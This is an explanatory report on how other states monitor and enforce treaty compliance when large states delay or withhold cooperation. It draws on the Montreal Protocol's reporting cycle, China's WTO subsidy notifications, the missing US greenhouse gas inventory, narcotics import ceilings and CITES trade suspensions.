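# Monitoring compliance with international agreements by large states that delay or do not cooperate

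## What does compliance mean when a large state delays?

International agreements are promises between states on matters such as the ozone layer, chemical weapons or trade. They bind only the states that consent to them. *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (Dunworth, 2019) notes that the international system, unlike a country's legal system, has no supreme body that can punish whoever breaks the rules. So states have to check, alone or through organisations they run together, whether the others are doing what they promised.

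The United Nations Environment Programme's *Guidelines on Compliance with and Enforcement of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* define compliance as the parties' fulfilment of their obligations, and implementation as the laws, policies and other steps by which they fulfil them. This definition of compliance is easy to apply to a state that openly breaks a rule. It is harder to apply to a state that signs but does not ratify, or that submits its figures two years late. Such a state may be breaking the agreement or using time that the agreement allows, and it can be hard to tell which from outside. If the state is as large as the United States, Russia or China, other states may hesitate to challenge it even once they know. Any future agreement on the computing power behind AI, which is covered by export licences but no treaty, would meet the same difficulty.

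### From signature to review

An obligation goes through several stages before anyone can check it, and a state can delay at each one. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, contains the general rules. According to LegaCarta's online summary, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the convention largely wrote down customs that already bound states, so many of its rules matter even to states that never joined it.

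Some treaties bind a state on signature alone, but where a treaty requires ratification, a state that has only signed has not yet consented to be bound. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the signatory only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and even that duty ends once the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. The convention sets no deadline for a signatory to decide whether to ratify.

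Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts a treaty, and it often requires parliamentary approval. In the United States, the president sends the Senate the treaty and a formal assessment of verification. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) adds that Congress will likely also receive a separate assessment from the intelligence agencies of how well they could monitor the treaty. These steps take time, but some of the delay is useful. UNEP advises states to check whether they are ready to comply and to close any gaps before ratifying. A state that puts the necessary laws in place first may serve an agreement better than one that ratifies immediately without them.

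A treaty may not be in force even after a state ratifies it. Unless the negotiating states agree on other conditions, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires all of them to consent to be bound before the treaty enters into force, so one state can delay it for all the others. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, and in 2019 Dunworth still listed it as not in force. Once a treaty is in force for a state that has consented to it, that state is a party and must perform the treaty in good faith.

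A state performs its obligations mostly within its own borders. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, must criminalize the development, production and use of chemical weapons in domestic law, which takes a statute and usually an agency with staff and a budget to apply it. The state then submits reports and declarations (formal statements of its sites, stocks or activities). Dunworth calls such duties secondary obligations, as distinct from primary ones such as the ban on using the weapons. Finally, the other parties, or a body acting for them, review these submissions. They cannot review a report until it arrives, and a question that all the parties must decide may have to wait for their next meeting, so an early delay pushes back every later step.

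### Which delays are breaches?

Five situations tend to run together in public argument, though they differ in law.

A state that stays outside the treaty does not breach it, because a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent (Article 34), although customary law may still require the same conduct. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, says that a verification system therefore cannot legally verify the compliance of a state that chose not to join. Others can still watch that state and make staying outside less attractive. For example, the *Montreal Protocol* (1987), which phases out chemicals that harm the ozone layer, required its parties to stop importing the first group of listed chemicals from non-parties as of 1 January 1990.

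A state may also use a grace period that the treaty grants. Under UNEP's *Article 5*, the protocol's current text on developing countries, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person of the first listed chemicals could delay complying with the original controls by ten years. Later controls also allow delays, with their own dates. The general schedule ends consumption of HCFCs, a family of refrigerant gases, in 2020, except for a small allowance for servicing old equipment and a few other uses. The schedule for Article 5 countries does so in 2030.

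These delays are lawful, but they come with obligations. A country in its grace period had to stay under the same 0.3 kilograms per head, and it has its own baselines and interim cuts, so others can monitor the delay and detect when the country exceeds its limits. Because the test counts consumption per person, it has an odd effect for large states. A country of a billion people could use almost 300,000 tonnes a year, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone, and still qualify.

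The third case is a state that ratifies a treaty and then fails to pass the laws it needs to comply. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a party may not invoke its internal law to justify a failure to perform, so a government whose parliament blocks the bill is as much in breach as one that never drafted it. The missing statute is itself the breach if the treaty requires legislation, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. But if the treaty requires only a result, or "any necessary measures", as the Biological Weapons Convention does, a state can argue that its existing law is enough, and the other parties may have to wait for an actual failure before they can prove it wrong.

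Partial or late reporting, the fourth case, is also a breach if the treaty sets a format and a date. Ifft, who wrote *Witness for the Prosecution* in 2005 after a career at the US State Department, counts missed deadlines and incomplete data among "technical or unintentional violations". He found such violations so widespread that a zero-tolerance policy would catch many countries, including the United States. The United States was late in carrying out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty it had championed. But the word "technical" can mislead, because a late report may come from a state that has met every limit or from one with something to hide, and nobody can tell which until the figures arrive.

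Finally, a state may suspend its participation or leave. It may lawfully withdraw under the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all the other parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it requires at least twelve months' notice. The grounds for suspension are similar, but a party may also, in some circumstances, suspend a treaty in response to another party's material breach, meaning a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A state that repudiates a treaty without any such ground commits a material breach itself.

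Partners that stay silent take a legal risk. Under Article 45, a state that knows of a breach and acts in a way that amounts to accepting that the treaty continues can lose the right to cite that breach later as a reason to suspend or end the treaty. Patience with a late party is often sensible, but recording an objection at the same time is safer.

### Monitoring, verification, assessment and enforcement

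Writers on arms control use "verification" in different senses. Ifft uses "monitoring" for gathering data and "verification" for the political judgement on whether a party complies, and notes that popular usage calls both "verification". UNIDIR also uses "verification" for both. DeSutter (2004), speaking in *Verification, Compliance, and Compliance Enforcement* as the US official responsible for the subject, used "verification" for assessing how far anyone can check an agreement, "compliance assessment" for judging whether a party has broken it, and "enforcement" for deciding how to respond to a breach.

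It helps to distinguish four activities. Monitoring is collecting information, by any method, on what a state does under an agreement. Verification is checking that information against other evidence. Assessment is judging whether a party meets its obligations. Enforcement is whatever others then do to bring it back into compliance, which in Dunworth's account ranges from technical and legal help to sanctions. Suppose a party reports how much of a banned gas it produced. Collecting the report is monitoring. Comparing it with the customs records of the party's trading partners is verification. A committee's finding that the party is over its limit is an assessment, and refusing to sell the party any more of the gas would be enforcement.

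Four methods recur across the treaties. A state's own reports are the cheapest, and UNEP expects them to be the main source of information in environmental agreements, even for verification. Trade licensing requires traders to apply for a permit, which an official can refuse, and every application leaves a record. Compliance panels examine whether a party meets its obligations and recommend or order a response. Széll (2004) traces them to negotiators who began to ask, some twenty years earlier, why environmental treaties provided so little for enforcement. Technical verification uses inspections, measurements or sensors to check a state's conduct without relying on its word. The online course *Verification and implementation* lists its usual forms, from routine inspections to satellites and seismic stations.

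A state that delays can withhold the written information that the first of these methods needs. The other methods depend on its cooperation to different degrees. Licences depend more on its trading partners, and satellites can observe its territory without its permission.

### Why size matters

A large state is legally bound by what a treaty requires of it, like any other party. Its size affects what the other parties can do about a breach without unacceptable harm to themselves.

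Countries usually put pressure on a state by restricting trade, which hurts both sides. When many countries stop selling to a small economy, each loses only a minor customer, but if they stop selling to a very large one, their exporters lose a main market and their factories may lose a supplier they cannot quickly replace. The harm varies by product, but the large state can estimate it too, and it will discount a threat that its partners would find painful to carry out.

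The treaty may also fail without the state. A limit on a pollutant or a weapon achieves little if it no longer binds the largest producer, and the legal remedy for breach makes this worse. Article 60 allows the other parties, if they are unanimous, to suspend or end a treaty between themselves and the defaulter, but that would release the defaulter from the limits they want it to keep. The remedy suits agreements to exchange benefits, such as landing rights for aircraft, much better than agreements meant to restrain every party. The problem is worse in a treaty between two states. Dunworth cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which collapsed after the United States withdrew.

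International law also permits a state to retaliate against another's violation through countermeasures. When the United States concluded that France had broken an air services agreement, it stopped French planes from landing, and a tribunal found in 1978 that it had not acted wrongly. France and the United States could each do the other some harm. A small state with a just complaint against a great power has the same right but far less power to use it, while the great power can retaliate whether or not the law permits it.

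A large state may also sit on the body that judges it. Serious cases under several arms treaties can go to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. Two-party commissions have no neutral member, and UNIDIR notes that they can deadlock when relations are poor. Courts do not solve this problem. The Marshall Islands sued all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate towards disarmament. Dunworth recounts that only the United Kingdom was both a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and subject to the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and that the case against it also failed because the court found no dispute it could decide.

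Monitoring can still constrain a large state. It has more trading partners than a small one, so more governments hold records of what it buys and sells. It may also care about its standing or want others to keep to the agreement. But UNIDIR concedes that verification does little to deter a party willing to bear the consequences of getting caught, and large states can bear more than small ones.

### Unable or unwilling

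The right response to a late state depends largely on whether it cannot comply or will not. A state that lacks money or trained officials needs help, and sanctions would leave it with even less of both. A state that has the means but prefers not to use them may take the help and keep delaying. Dunworth describes two schools of thought that line up with these cases, though neither can be right about every late state. Some scholars think states comply only when it directly serves their interests, so they rely on penalties. Others give weight to reputation and long-term interest, so they prefer to assist and encourage.

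Treaties try to distinguish states that cannot comply from those that choose not to. Under UNEP's *Article 5*, a developing country may notify the secretariat that it has taken all practicable steps and still cannot meet its obligations because the promised finance and technology did not come. Nobody may then invoke the non-compliance procedure against it until the parties next meet. UNIDIR wants any compliance process to determine which failures are deliberate, and DeSutter reported that the United States makes this distinction "whenever we can".

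Monitoring can show that a factory is still running, a law has not been passed or a column in a table is empty. The same record could come from a ministry with no budget or a government that is deliberately delaying. Ifft considers judging intentions harder than gathering or interpreting data, and cites Iran, whose intentions would remain in question even if everyone agreed on the facts. Some behaviour offers clues. A state that sets out a compliance plan with dated benchmarks, as UNEP suggests, gives others commitments they can hold it to, and a state that turns down assistance it said it needed weakens its claim that it is unable to comply. These clues are not conclusive, because a government that wants to appear unable to comply can also produce such a plan.

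A large state's reasons for delay are easier to judge in one respect and harder in another. A state that can pay for a nuclear arsenal cannot easily claim that it lacks the money for a reporting office. Yet Russia missed its deadline for ending the use of CFCs, the best-known ozone-destroying gases, during an economic collapse, and in the United States the president may want to comply when the Senate does not. Once a treaty is in force for the United States, the law treats noncompliance caused by such a disagreement as a plain failure to perform, but the other parties still have to decide whether pressure would help the president or the Senate.

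## What do late or missing reports reveal?

To judge a late report, other parties need to know what the state had to report, when the report was due and how reports are normally handled once they arrive. Article 7 of the Montreal Protocol is a good model because every party reports under it each year and a public record shows which figures the reviewers questioned.

### The reporting cycle

Reporting under the Montreal Protocol starts with a baseline, the level in one or more reference years that is used to calculate later limits. Without it, nobody can tell whether a country is over its limit. A party must submit baseline data within six months of ratifying the protocol or an amendment that adds new chemicals. The most recent amendment, agreed in Kigali, added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. According to UNEP's *Report of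 the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026), six countries that had recently ratified this amendment, including Nepal and Saudi Arabia, missed the deadline.

After that the party fills in a form each year, stating how much of each chemical it produced, imported, exported and destroyed. The protocol defines consumption, roughly, as production plus imports minus exports, and nobody measures it directly. A country that makes 900 tonnes, imports none and exports 500 therefore counts as having consumed 400, even if part of that is still in a warehouse.

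The form is due by 30 September of the following year, but the parties encourage each other to file by 30 June because the fund that helps developing countries comply uses the figures in its work.

The protocol's secretariat then checks the forms and asks about blank cells, because a blank can mean that a party had nothing to report, didn't know the figure, or didn't want to give it. Eight parties left cells blank in their forms for 2024. The secretariat wrote to all of them, and all eight replied that they had meant zero.

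An apparent breach in a state's first set of figures is weak evidence of a real one until the state has had a chance to answer. The parties had declared Zambia in breach for consuming HFCs equivalent to 857,857 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against a limit of 699,513. Zambia reviewed its figures and found that it had counted refrigerant mixtures twice, once as mixtures and again as their separate ingredients. It checked its corrected data for 2024 against the records of its revenue authority and statistics agency, and the new figures were within the limit. Five other countries that appeared to be over their limits for 2024 also sent in corrected data.

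Cases that remain open go to the Implementation Committee, the protocol's compliance panel, and then to the annual meeting of the parties. The committee's report and the meeting's decisions are public and name the countries concerned, including any that ignored the secretariat's letters.

Reporting is slow even when states meet their deadlines. States did not have to report gas produced in January 2025 until 30 September 2026, almost 21 months later. If a state reports late, the information may be too old to act on. In July 2026 the committee was still asking Armenia for its 2024 figures.

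### When two countries' figures disagree

A report that arrives on time can also be wrong. Monitors can check it against mirror data, the records that trading partners keep of the same shipments.

Suppose country A reports exporting 500 tonnes of a refrigerant to country B, and B reports importing only 320 tonnes from A. When the two countries calculate their consumption, A subtracts 500 tonnes and B adds 320, so 180 tonnes count against neither country's limit. The gap does not show which country is at fault, because A could have overstated its exports or B could have understated its imports to lower its own consumption on paper.

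Several innocent explanations are possible. Some of the gas may have left A in December and reached B in January. B may have recorded a mixture under a different heading, or recorded the import without naming the source country. Or the gas may have only passed through B on its way to a third country, C, whose forms nobody has compared yet.

The explanations that involve wrongdoing concern the same ports and paperwork. An exporter in A may have invented a sale to B and sold the gas at home. An importer in B may have declared the gas as another product or not declared it. B's officials may also have knowingly reported less than the true figure to stay under the limit.

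Different records separate these explanations:

- If timing is the cause, the carrier's papers will show gas at sea on 31 December, and the gap should reverse the next year, when B records imports that A has already counted.
- If B used another heading, the invoices and customs codes will match A's shipments in quantity and date.
- If the gas went on to C, the carrier's papers will name the final port and C's customs office should have an entry.
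- If the sale was invented, A's port will have no record of the departure and no carrier will have charged for it.
- If someone smuggled the gas into B, A's port and the carrier will both have records but B's customs office will have none, or will have an entry for a different product.

If the carriers' papers account for 70 tonnes at sea and C's records for another 50, 60 tonnes remain unexplained. If A's port has no record that those 60 tonnes left, A exported only 440 tonnes. A made 900 tonnes and imported none, so it consumed 460 tonnes rather than 400. If its limit was 420, it broke the treaty. Only a third of the original gap is evidence of a breach, and finding that evidence took records from three governments and a shipping company.

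The Montreal Protocol's parties do exchange such figures, though with gaps. UNEP reports that exporters named the destination for 99 per cent of the exports they reported for 2024, but importers named the source for only 72 per cent of their imports. In May 2026 the secretariat sent the export data to the 161 countries that exporters had listed as destinations. In April it had offered the matching import data to the 71 countries that importers had listed as sources, but only 25 confirmed that they wanted it. The other 46 may have had no one free to study the data, but a government that suspected its own exporters of inventing sales would want to see it.

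Mirror data also has a gap that matters for large states, because it covers only goods that cross a border. If a country makes a gas and uses it at home, no trading partner has a record of it, although atmospheric measurements can sometimes detect what the country's reports omit. Trading partners would also have no record of AI chips that a country both makes and installs itself.

### China's subsidy notifications

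Subsidies do not cross a border, so no trading partner has its own record of them. The World Trade Organization (WTO) relies on each member to report its own subsidies. The Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures requires members to notify the others every two years of their specific subsidies, meaning those that go to particular companies or industries.

China joined in 2001. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *2025 Annual Subsidy Enforcement Report to Congress* (2025) gives the dates of its main notifications, and the first three came years apart:

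| Submitted | Period covered | Content, in the US account |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2001–2004 | Central government only |
| 2011 | 2005–2008 | Central government only |
| October 2015 | 2009–2014 | Central government only |
| July 2016 | 2001–2014 | First local programmes, a very small sample |
| 2018 | 2015–2016 | First to combine central and local programmes |
| July 2019 | 2017–2018 | About 500 programmes, from every province |
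| July 2023 | Not stated | Over 150 programmes, mostly social welfare or otherwise not notifiable |

The department adds that the first three notifications omitted central government support for steel, aluminium and ocean fishing, and that the 2018 notification arrived the day before the WTO reviewed China's trade policy. The department is not a neutral source, since in January 2025 it had 87 orders in force imposing countervailing duties (extra tariffs meant to offset a foreign subsidy) on Chinese goods. But the dates are easy to check, and *Two Decades of Chinese Industry Subsidies* (Xiang, Yin and Zi, 2025), which defends China's record, gives the same years for the first three.

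The United States first raised questions, complaining in WTO's *Transitional Review Mechanism Pursuant to Section 18 of the Protocol* (2009) that China had not reported any subsidies from provincial or local governments. Two years later it used a stronger tool, a counter-notification under Article 25.10 of the agreement. That article allows a member to ask another about a subsidy it has not notified and, if no notification follows, to bring the matter before the WTO's subsidies committee. In practice, one state files part of another's report.

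On 6 October 2011 the United States submitted a list of nearly 200 Chinese subsidy programmes to the WTO. According to USTR's *United States Details China and India Subsidy Programs in Submission to WTO* (2011), US officials had found them through an investigation of China's green technology policies, three earlier WTO disputes and their own countervailing duty cases. The United States also listed 50 Indian programmes that day. India had recently filed its first notification in almost ten years, which included only three programmes.

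WTO's *Request from the United States to China Pursuant to Article 25.10* (2011) lists programmes that China had left out of its WTO notifications. Most entries give the title of a Chinese government document with its number or date, and some give a web address. The United States offered copies of the documents to any delegation that wanted them. China had not kept all of these programmes secret, so other governments could identify some that it had not reported, but they had to find and translate hundreds of documents to do so.

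More than 100 of the measures were local, but 83 of those came from one central initiative to promote "famous export brands". The United States took this as a sign that many more remained unreported. It also left out some programmes it knew about, because the evidence contained companies' confidential information. Many of the listed measures had already ended, some after the United States challenged them at the WTO.

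China's second notification also came in 2011. The United States still counted only one in its October request, so the second must have arrived in the last twelve weeks of the year. The timing suggests that the counter-notification had some effect, though China may already have been preparing the document. Any effect was limited, because the notification covered nothing after 2008 and included no local programmes.

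The United States filed a second counter-notification in 2014, covering over 100 subsidies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Subsidies Enforcement*. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2016) describes a third, on what China calls strategic and emerging industries, and the U.S. Department of Commerce (2017) describes a fourth, on fisheries. China first reported local programmes in July 2016, but Xiang and colleagues attribute this change to a request from the European Union, so it is unclear how much the American filings contributed.

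Xiang and colleagues tried to test whether China hid its subsidies or was slow to count them. They collected 3,559 mentions of subsidies in US countervailing duty cases against Chinese companies, looked for each one in China's notifications, and found about 80 per cent of them there. Export credits were the most common of the missing subsidies, and some of the others, such as awards to individuals, barely qualified as subsidies. They found no sign that the gaps clustered in particular kinds of industry, though their estimates were imprecise. They attribute the early delays to inexperience and a lack of capacity, and report that China later set up special working groups to file on time.

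This is the best evidence in China's favour, and it makes the broadest claims of concealment hard to sustain. But it addresses a narrower question than the one the United States raised. The database includes notifications that came years late, so a programme can count as reported even if other members could not see it while it was affecting their industries. The 80 per cent is a share of mentions, not of money. The study covers only direct payments and tax breaks, while much of the dispute is about cheap loans and other support through state-owned companies.

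The gaps are most obvious in reports about money. According to the Irish Examiner's *WTO cites a 'lack of transparency' on China's industrial subsidies*, the WTO found that China's notifications do not show how much it spends in sectors such as electric vehicles, semiconductors and steel. In Xinhua's *China says OECD report findings on industrial subsidies one-sided, arbitrary* (2026), China's commerce ministry maintains that the country's subsidies follow WTO rules and that it meets its transparency obligations.

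### The missing US climate inventory

Developed countries are due to submit an inventory of their greenhouse gas emissions by 15 April each year under the 1992 UN climate convention. The United States missed the 2025 deadline.

Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already compiled the figures. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, obtained the inventory through a freedom of information request and published it that May. But because the government had not submitted the inventory, it could not go through the convention's expert review in the usual way.

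This substitute worked because officials had prepared the inventory before their superiors decided not to send it. It may not work again. The inventory relies partly on emissions reports from large plants, and in September 2025 the EPA proposed to end most of the programme that collects them. Outsiders can still estimate carbon dioxide emissions from fuel-use statistics, but methane leaks and industrial gases are much harder to estimate without company data.

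The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, but the older convention also requires it to compile and publish an inventory. President Trump ordered a withdrawal from that convention on 7 January 2026. Withdrawal takes effect a year after the UN receives formal notice, so the United States remains a party, with a duty to report, until at least January 2027. That duty covers the inventory due in April 2026. The parties set the April date in later decisions rather than in the convention itself. A government could use this to dispute the deadline, but not the duty to report.

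### Is silence informative?

A missing report is weaker evidence that a state is hiding something if states with nothing to hide are also often late. How often they are late varies a great deal between treaties.

Late reports are now rare under the Montreal Protocol. UNEP recorded that 170 of the 198 parties filed their 2024 figures by the deadline of 30 September 2025, and 194 had done so a month later. By July 2026 only Armenia's 2024 figures were missing, and 113 parties had already filed for 2025, more than two months early. Missing reports are common at the WTO, however. When announcing a 2026 workshop for officials from developing countries, the WTO acknowledged that compliance with the duty to notify subsidies "remains low".

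Part of the difference probably comes from who reads the reports. The ozone secretariat checks every form and chases the missing ones, and the parties treat a failure to report as a breach in itself. The WTO's secretariat has no mandate to analyse subsidy notifications. Xiang and colleagues recount that it once turned one round of notifications into a public database, but soon stopped because some members objected. The WTO also has no explicit penalty for failing to notify.

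A late report is stronger evidence of a hidden breach when honest states are rarely late. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 100 states are hiding a breach and 6 of those 10 report late. If half of the 90 honest states are also late because they have few trained staff, there are 45 late honest states, and a late report raises the chance of a hidden breach only from 10 per cent to about 12. Now suppose that all the states have well-funded statistical offices and only 5 per cent of the honest ones are late. The same 6 guilty states are late, but only 4.5 honest states are late on average, so the chance is about 57 per cent.

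A missing report therefore reveals very little when the state is poor, but should reveal more when it is rich. The ozone record supports the claim about poor states better than the one about rich states. Four parties had not filed their 2024 figures by the end of October 2025: Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland and Sao Tome and Principe. All but Armenia have since reported, and all three were within their limits, including Iceland, a rich state with enough trained officials.

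The breaches came from countries that did report. Israel's own figures for 2024 showed 4.33 tonnes of HCFCs (weighted by their effect on ozone) against a limit of 1.60, and North Korea's showed it exceeding its limits in three separate years. A rule of suspecting whoever is late would have been wrong in all three cases that can now be checked. States that don't report may still have breached their limits, since an unreported breach appears in the committee's record only if someone else discovers it.

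A large state may also fail to report for reasons other than hiding a breach. The United States' failure to report in 2025 showed that its government no longer wanted to take part. It revealed almost nothing about emissions. Those figures were available to anyone a few weeks later and were in line with a published series going back decades. China's case is more mixed. Inexperience is a fair explanation for a first notification in 2006, but a much less convincing one for the absence of any local programme from its notifications until 2016. By then China had spent years defending such programmes in WTO disputes, and its officials clearly knew about them.

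Xiang and colleagues found that in the 2023 round the United States left a higher share of the mandatory questions unanswered than China or any other major economy.

How a state responds to a narrow question is a more useful test than whether its report is late. An understaffed ministry can usually say whether one named programme exists, and will often accept help with the rest. If a well-staffed government will not answer that question even after another state has sent it the title and number of the government's own document, inability is no longer a plausible explanation.

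## How do trade licences reach a state that will not cooperate?

A government that submits no reports may still need goods that only a few other countries make. Those countries can require their exporters to get a permit for each shipment, and can refuse it if the buyer's country has not met some condition. This licensing gate works even if the buyer's government signs no treaty and admits no inspectors, because an official of the seller's government makes the decision. Each application also gives the exporting country a record of the goods, quantity and destination, even if the importing country reports nothing.

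The drug treaties offer about a century of experience with such a gate.

### How the drug treaties ration imports

May (1950), in *The Evolution of the International Control of Narcotic Drugs*, recounts that Britain developed the import certificate for other purposes during the First World War. A convention signed in Geneva in 1925 then required it for drugs, partly to make slower countries adopt what others were already doing. A company could export morphine only if the importing country's government certified that the drug was for medical or scientific use and the exporting country's government authorised the shipment. Both governments therefore had a record of each sale. The convention also created a Permanent Central Board to monitor the trade figures. Its members did not represent governments, so no large state had a delegate there to protect it.

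Certificates controlled individual sales but not their total. A ministry that signed enough of them could import far more morphine than its hospitals used. The 1931 convention, printed in the US State Department's *Treaty Series No. 863* (1931), added a yearly ceiling for each drug in each country.

By 1 August, each party had to send the board an estimate of how much of each drug it would need the following year and explain its method. The estimate covered medical and scientific use, conversion into other drugs, and changes in stocks. A Supervisory Body of four experts examined the estimate and could ask questions, but could change the figure only if the government agreed. If a country sent no estimate, the experts set one as far as they could, even if the country was outside the convention. They had to circulate all the figures by 1 November, so exporting governments knew the ceilings before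 the year began.

A country could then import its estimate plus its exports, minus what it made at home. If its estimate was 100 kilograms and it exported 20 and made 30, it could import 90.

Exporting governments enforced the ceiling. A government that authorised an export of morphine or cocaine to a country outside both conventions had to tell the board immediately, and for 5 kilograms or more it had to ask the board first. If the board saw from the returns that exports to any country had passed that country's ceiling, it notified all the parties. They could then authorise no new exports there for the rest of the year, unless a supplementary estimate covered both the excess and the new order, or the exporting government considered the shipment essential in the interests of humanity or for treating the sick.

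Suppose a government outside the convention refuses to send an estimate, and the experts set its morphine ceiling at 200 kilograms. By September, the governments of three exporting countries have licensed a total of 190 kilograms, and an exporter in a fourth country receives an order for 30. That country's government must ask the board, which knows from the earlier notifications that only 10 kilograms remain. The fourth government can therefore license no more than 10. The buyer's government has not agreed to any of these rules, but the simplest way for it to get the other 20 kilograms is to send the figures it has been withholding.

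A government that filed an estimate had more control because it set its own ceiling, which the experts could question but not overrule. The system therefore worked better against a state that filed no estimate than against one that filed too high an estimate. Large states also did not disclose some of their figures. The Supervisory Body could not demand details about drugs for government use, and the United States declared when signing that it was impracticable to report government purchases separately.

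The ceilings could reach countries that had never accepted them because, as May explains, these countries needed drugs that only a limited number of others, all parties to the treaties, could supply. The negotiators planned for this by requiring 25 states to ratify the 1931 convention before it could enter into force, including any four of eight named states, among them Germany, Switzerland and the United States. The convention entered into force on 9 July 1933, according to the treaty record in the United Nations' *Convention for limiting the Manufacture and regulating the Distribution of Narcotic Drugs* (1931).

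### The system since 1961

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 replaced the 1931 convention between its parties and kept both the estimates and the certificates. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), an independent body of experts, now confirms each government's estimate and sets the estimate for any government that does not supply one.

Under Article 31 of the 1961 convention, an importer of morphine now obtains a certificate from its own government and sends it to the exporter. The exporter shows the certificate to its own government and receives an export authorisation, a copy of which travels with the goods. When the goods arrive, the importing government returns the authorisation with a note of the amount received. Exporting governments must also keep their shipments within the importing country's total estimate, plus any amount meant for re-export.

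This procedure requires the importing government to sign the certificate. If it refuses, it cannot legally import the drugs, so it cannot escape control by staying silent.

The ceilings apply even when a government does not report on time, because INCB can set the estimate itself, though they are then less accurate. According to its report for 2024, INCB had received estimates for 2025 from 167 countries and territories by November 2024, or 78 per cent of those it had asked. That year 33 countries were operating on estimates that INCB had set for them. Reporting on past use was worse, with only 99 governments filing their annual statistics for 2023 by the deadline.

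INCB finds that governments run the import and export system "without major challenges", although it is judging a system it helps to run. May claimed that the earlier treaties had large effects. He reported that heroin manufacture fell from 1,347 kilograms in 1933 to 581 in 1947, and that the number of addicts in one large country fell from 250,000 to 40,000 in about two decades. The Second World War took place in those years, so the treaties cannot account for all of the decline.

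The ceilings can also leave patients without pain relief if a careless ministry sets its estimate too low. INCB (2026) notes that many developing countries still use very little morphine even though the world has enough raw material to make it. One possible reason is that their governments' estimates fall short of medical need.

None of this evidence shows that trade licences can stop a large state determined to get around them. The ten states that had joined neither version of the 1961 convention by November 2024 included Kiribati, Nauru and South Sudan, and none of the ten was large. The rules for non-members now apply to only these few states, all of which depend on imports.

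### Bans on trade with outsiders

The drug treaties let outsiders buy up to a ceiling. Two later agreements refuse some sales to them altogether.

UNEP's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003) lists trade with non-parties (Article 4) and licensing (Article 4B) as separate articles of the Montreal Protocol. After the import ban of 1990, parties also had to stop exporting the first listed chemicals to non-parties from 1993. Article 4 allows a non-party to keep trading if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the controls and has submitted data to show it, as a party would. A state that joined the protocol but rejected a later amendment counts as a non-party for the chemicals that amendment added.

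The ban on trade with non-parties does not begin until 1 January 2033 for the HFCs added by the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Parties to the amendment had to license all HFC imports and exports by 1 January 2019, or within three months of the amendment binding them if that was later. Developing countries could wait until 2021. In the roughly fourteen years between the first licensing deadline and the ban, the licences mainly serve to collect information, and a state can stay outside the amendment without losing its suppliers.

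The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade with states that have not joined it, more tightly for more dangerous chemicals. Schedule 2 lists chemicals that have some peaceful uses but could also help to make weapons, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas. Since April 2000, parties have been allowed to trade these only with each other. Schedule 3 lists chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics. Parties may sell these to a state outside the convention only if its government certifies what the chemicals are for, who will use them and that nobody will pass them on.

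Such a certificate is only a government's statement, and the convention gives the seller no right to inspect the factory. But the certificate names a user and a purpose, so if the phosgene later turns up elsewhere, the seller can show that the statement was false.

Both bans put more pressure on states that depend on buying or selling the goods abroad. The Montreal Protocol's ban covers both imports and exports, so a state outside the agreement that makes all its own chemicals still loses its export sales. That loss may matter little to a country with a huge home market.

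### Wildlife permits and who gets suspended

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, or CITES, has been in force since 1975 and has 185 parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). It sorts the species it covers into three lists, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Appendix I covers species threatened with extinction and bans commercial trade in them. Appendix II covers species that could decline if trade in them is not controlled, and Appendix III covers species for which one country has asked others for help.

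Under CITES, the exporting country issues the export permits, so the state under suspicion often controls the paperwork. A corrupt or careless wildlife office can issue genuine permits for animals that poachers caught. Importing countries therefore have to stop the trade by refusing the permits.

Under CITES, for example, when a species moves to Appendix II under certain precautionary rules, any party can report that another is not managing its trade or quotas properly. If the secretariat cannot resolve the problem, the Standing Committee can consult the reported party and then recommend that all parties suspend trade with it. The recommendation has no effect unless the buying countries follow it.

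The available counts are too small to show whether suspensions fall mostly on small states. In its review of heavily traded plants, CITES recorded four suspensions that had lasted more than two years and remained under review in 2022. In November of that year, the Standing Committee considered three plant cases, keeping India's red sandalwood under review and dropping the cases of Nepal and Paraguay. India, the largest of the three countries, got the least favourable result, but three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

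Even a full count of suspensions could be misleading, because many cover a single species and so fall on the countries where that species lives. A tropical country with many listed species and few wildlife officers will face more of these cases than a rich country in a cold climate, regardless of how much political influence either has. A fair test would compare how the committee treats large and small states that have failed in similar ways.

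Whether a country's exports are suspended may depend more on the interests of buyers than on the size of the seller. Rise for Animals, a campaign group, claims that CITES member states that buy monkeys blocked a proposal to suspend Cambodia's exports of long-tailed macaques, despite evidence that officials were involved in poaching. The group is partisan and is repeating someone else's account, but if the claim is true, buyers protected a small country because they wanted its exports. A large state sells more things to more countries, so more of them would have a reason to protect it.

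### When a gate fails

The simplest way for a state to get around trade licences is to make the good itself. Under the 1931 convention, domestic production was supposed to reduce what a country could import, but the halt on exports depended on trade figures alone. If a country estimated that it needed 200 kilograms of a drug and made 150 itself, its import limit was 50, but the halt would not begin until exports to it had passed 200. By then it could have had 350 kilograms. The board could object when it saw the annual production figures, if the country sent them.

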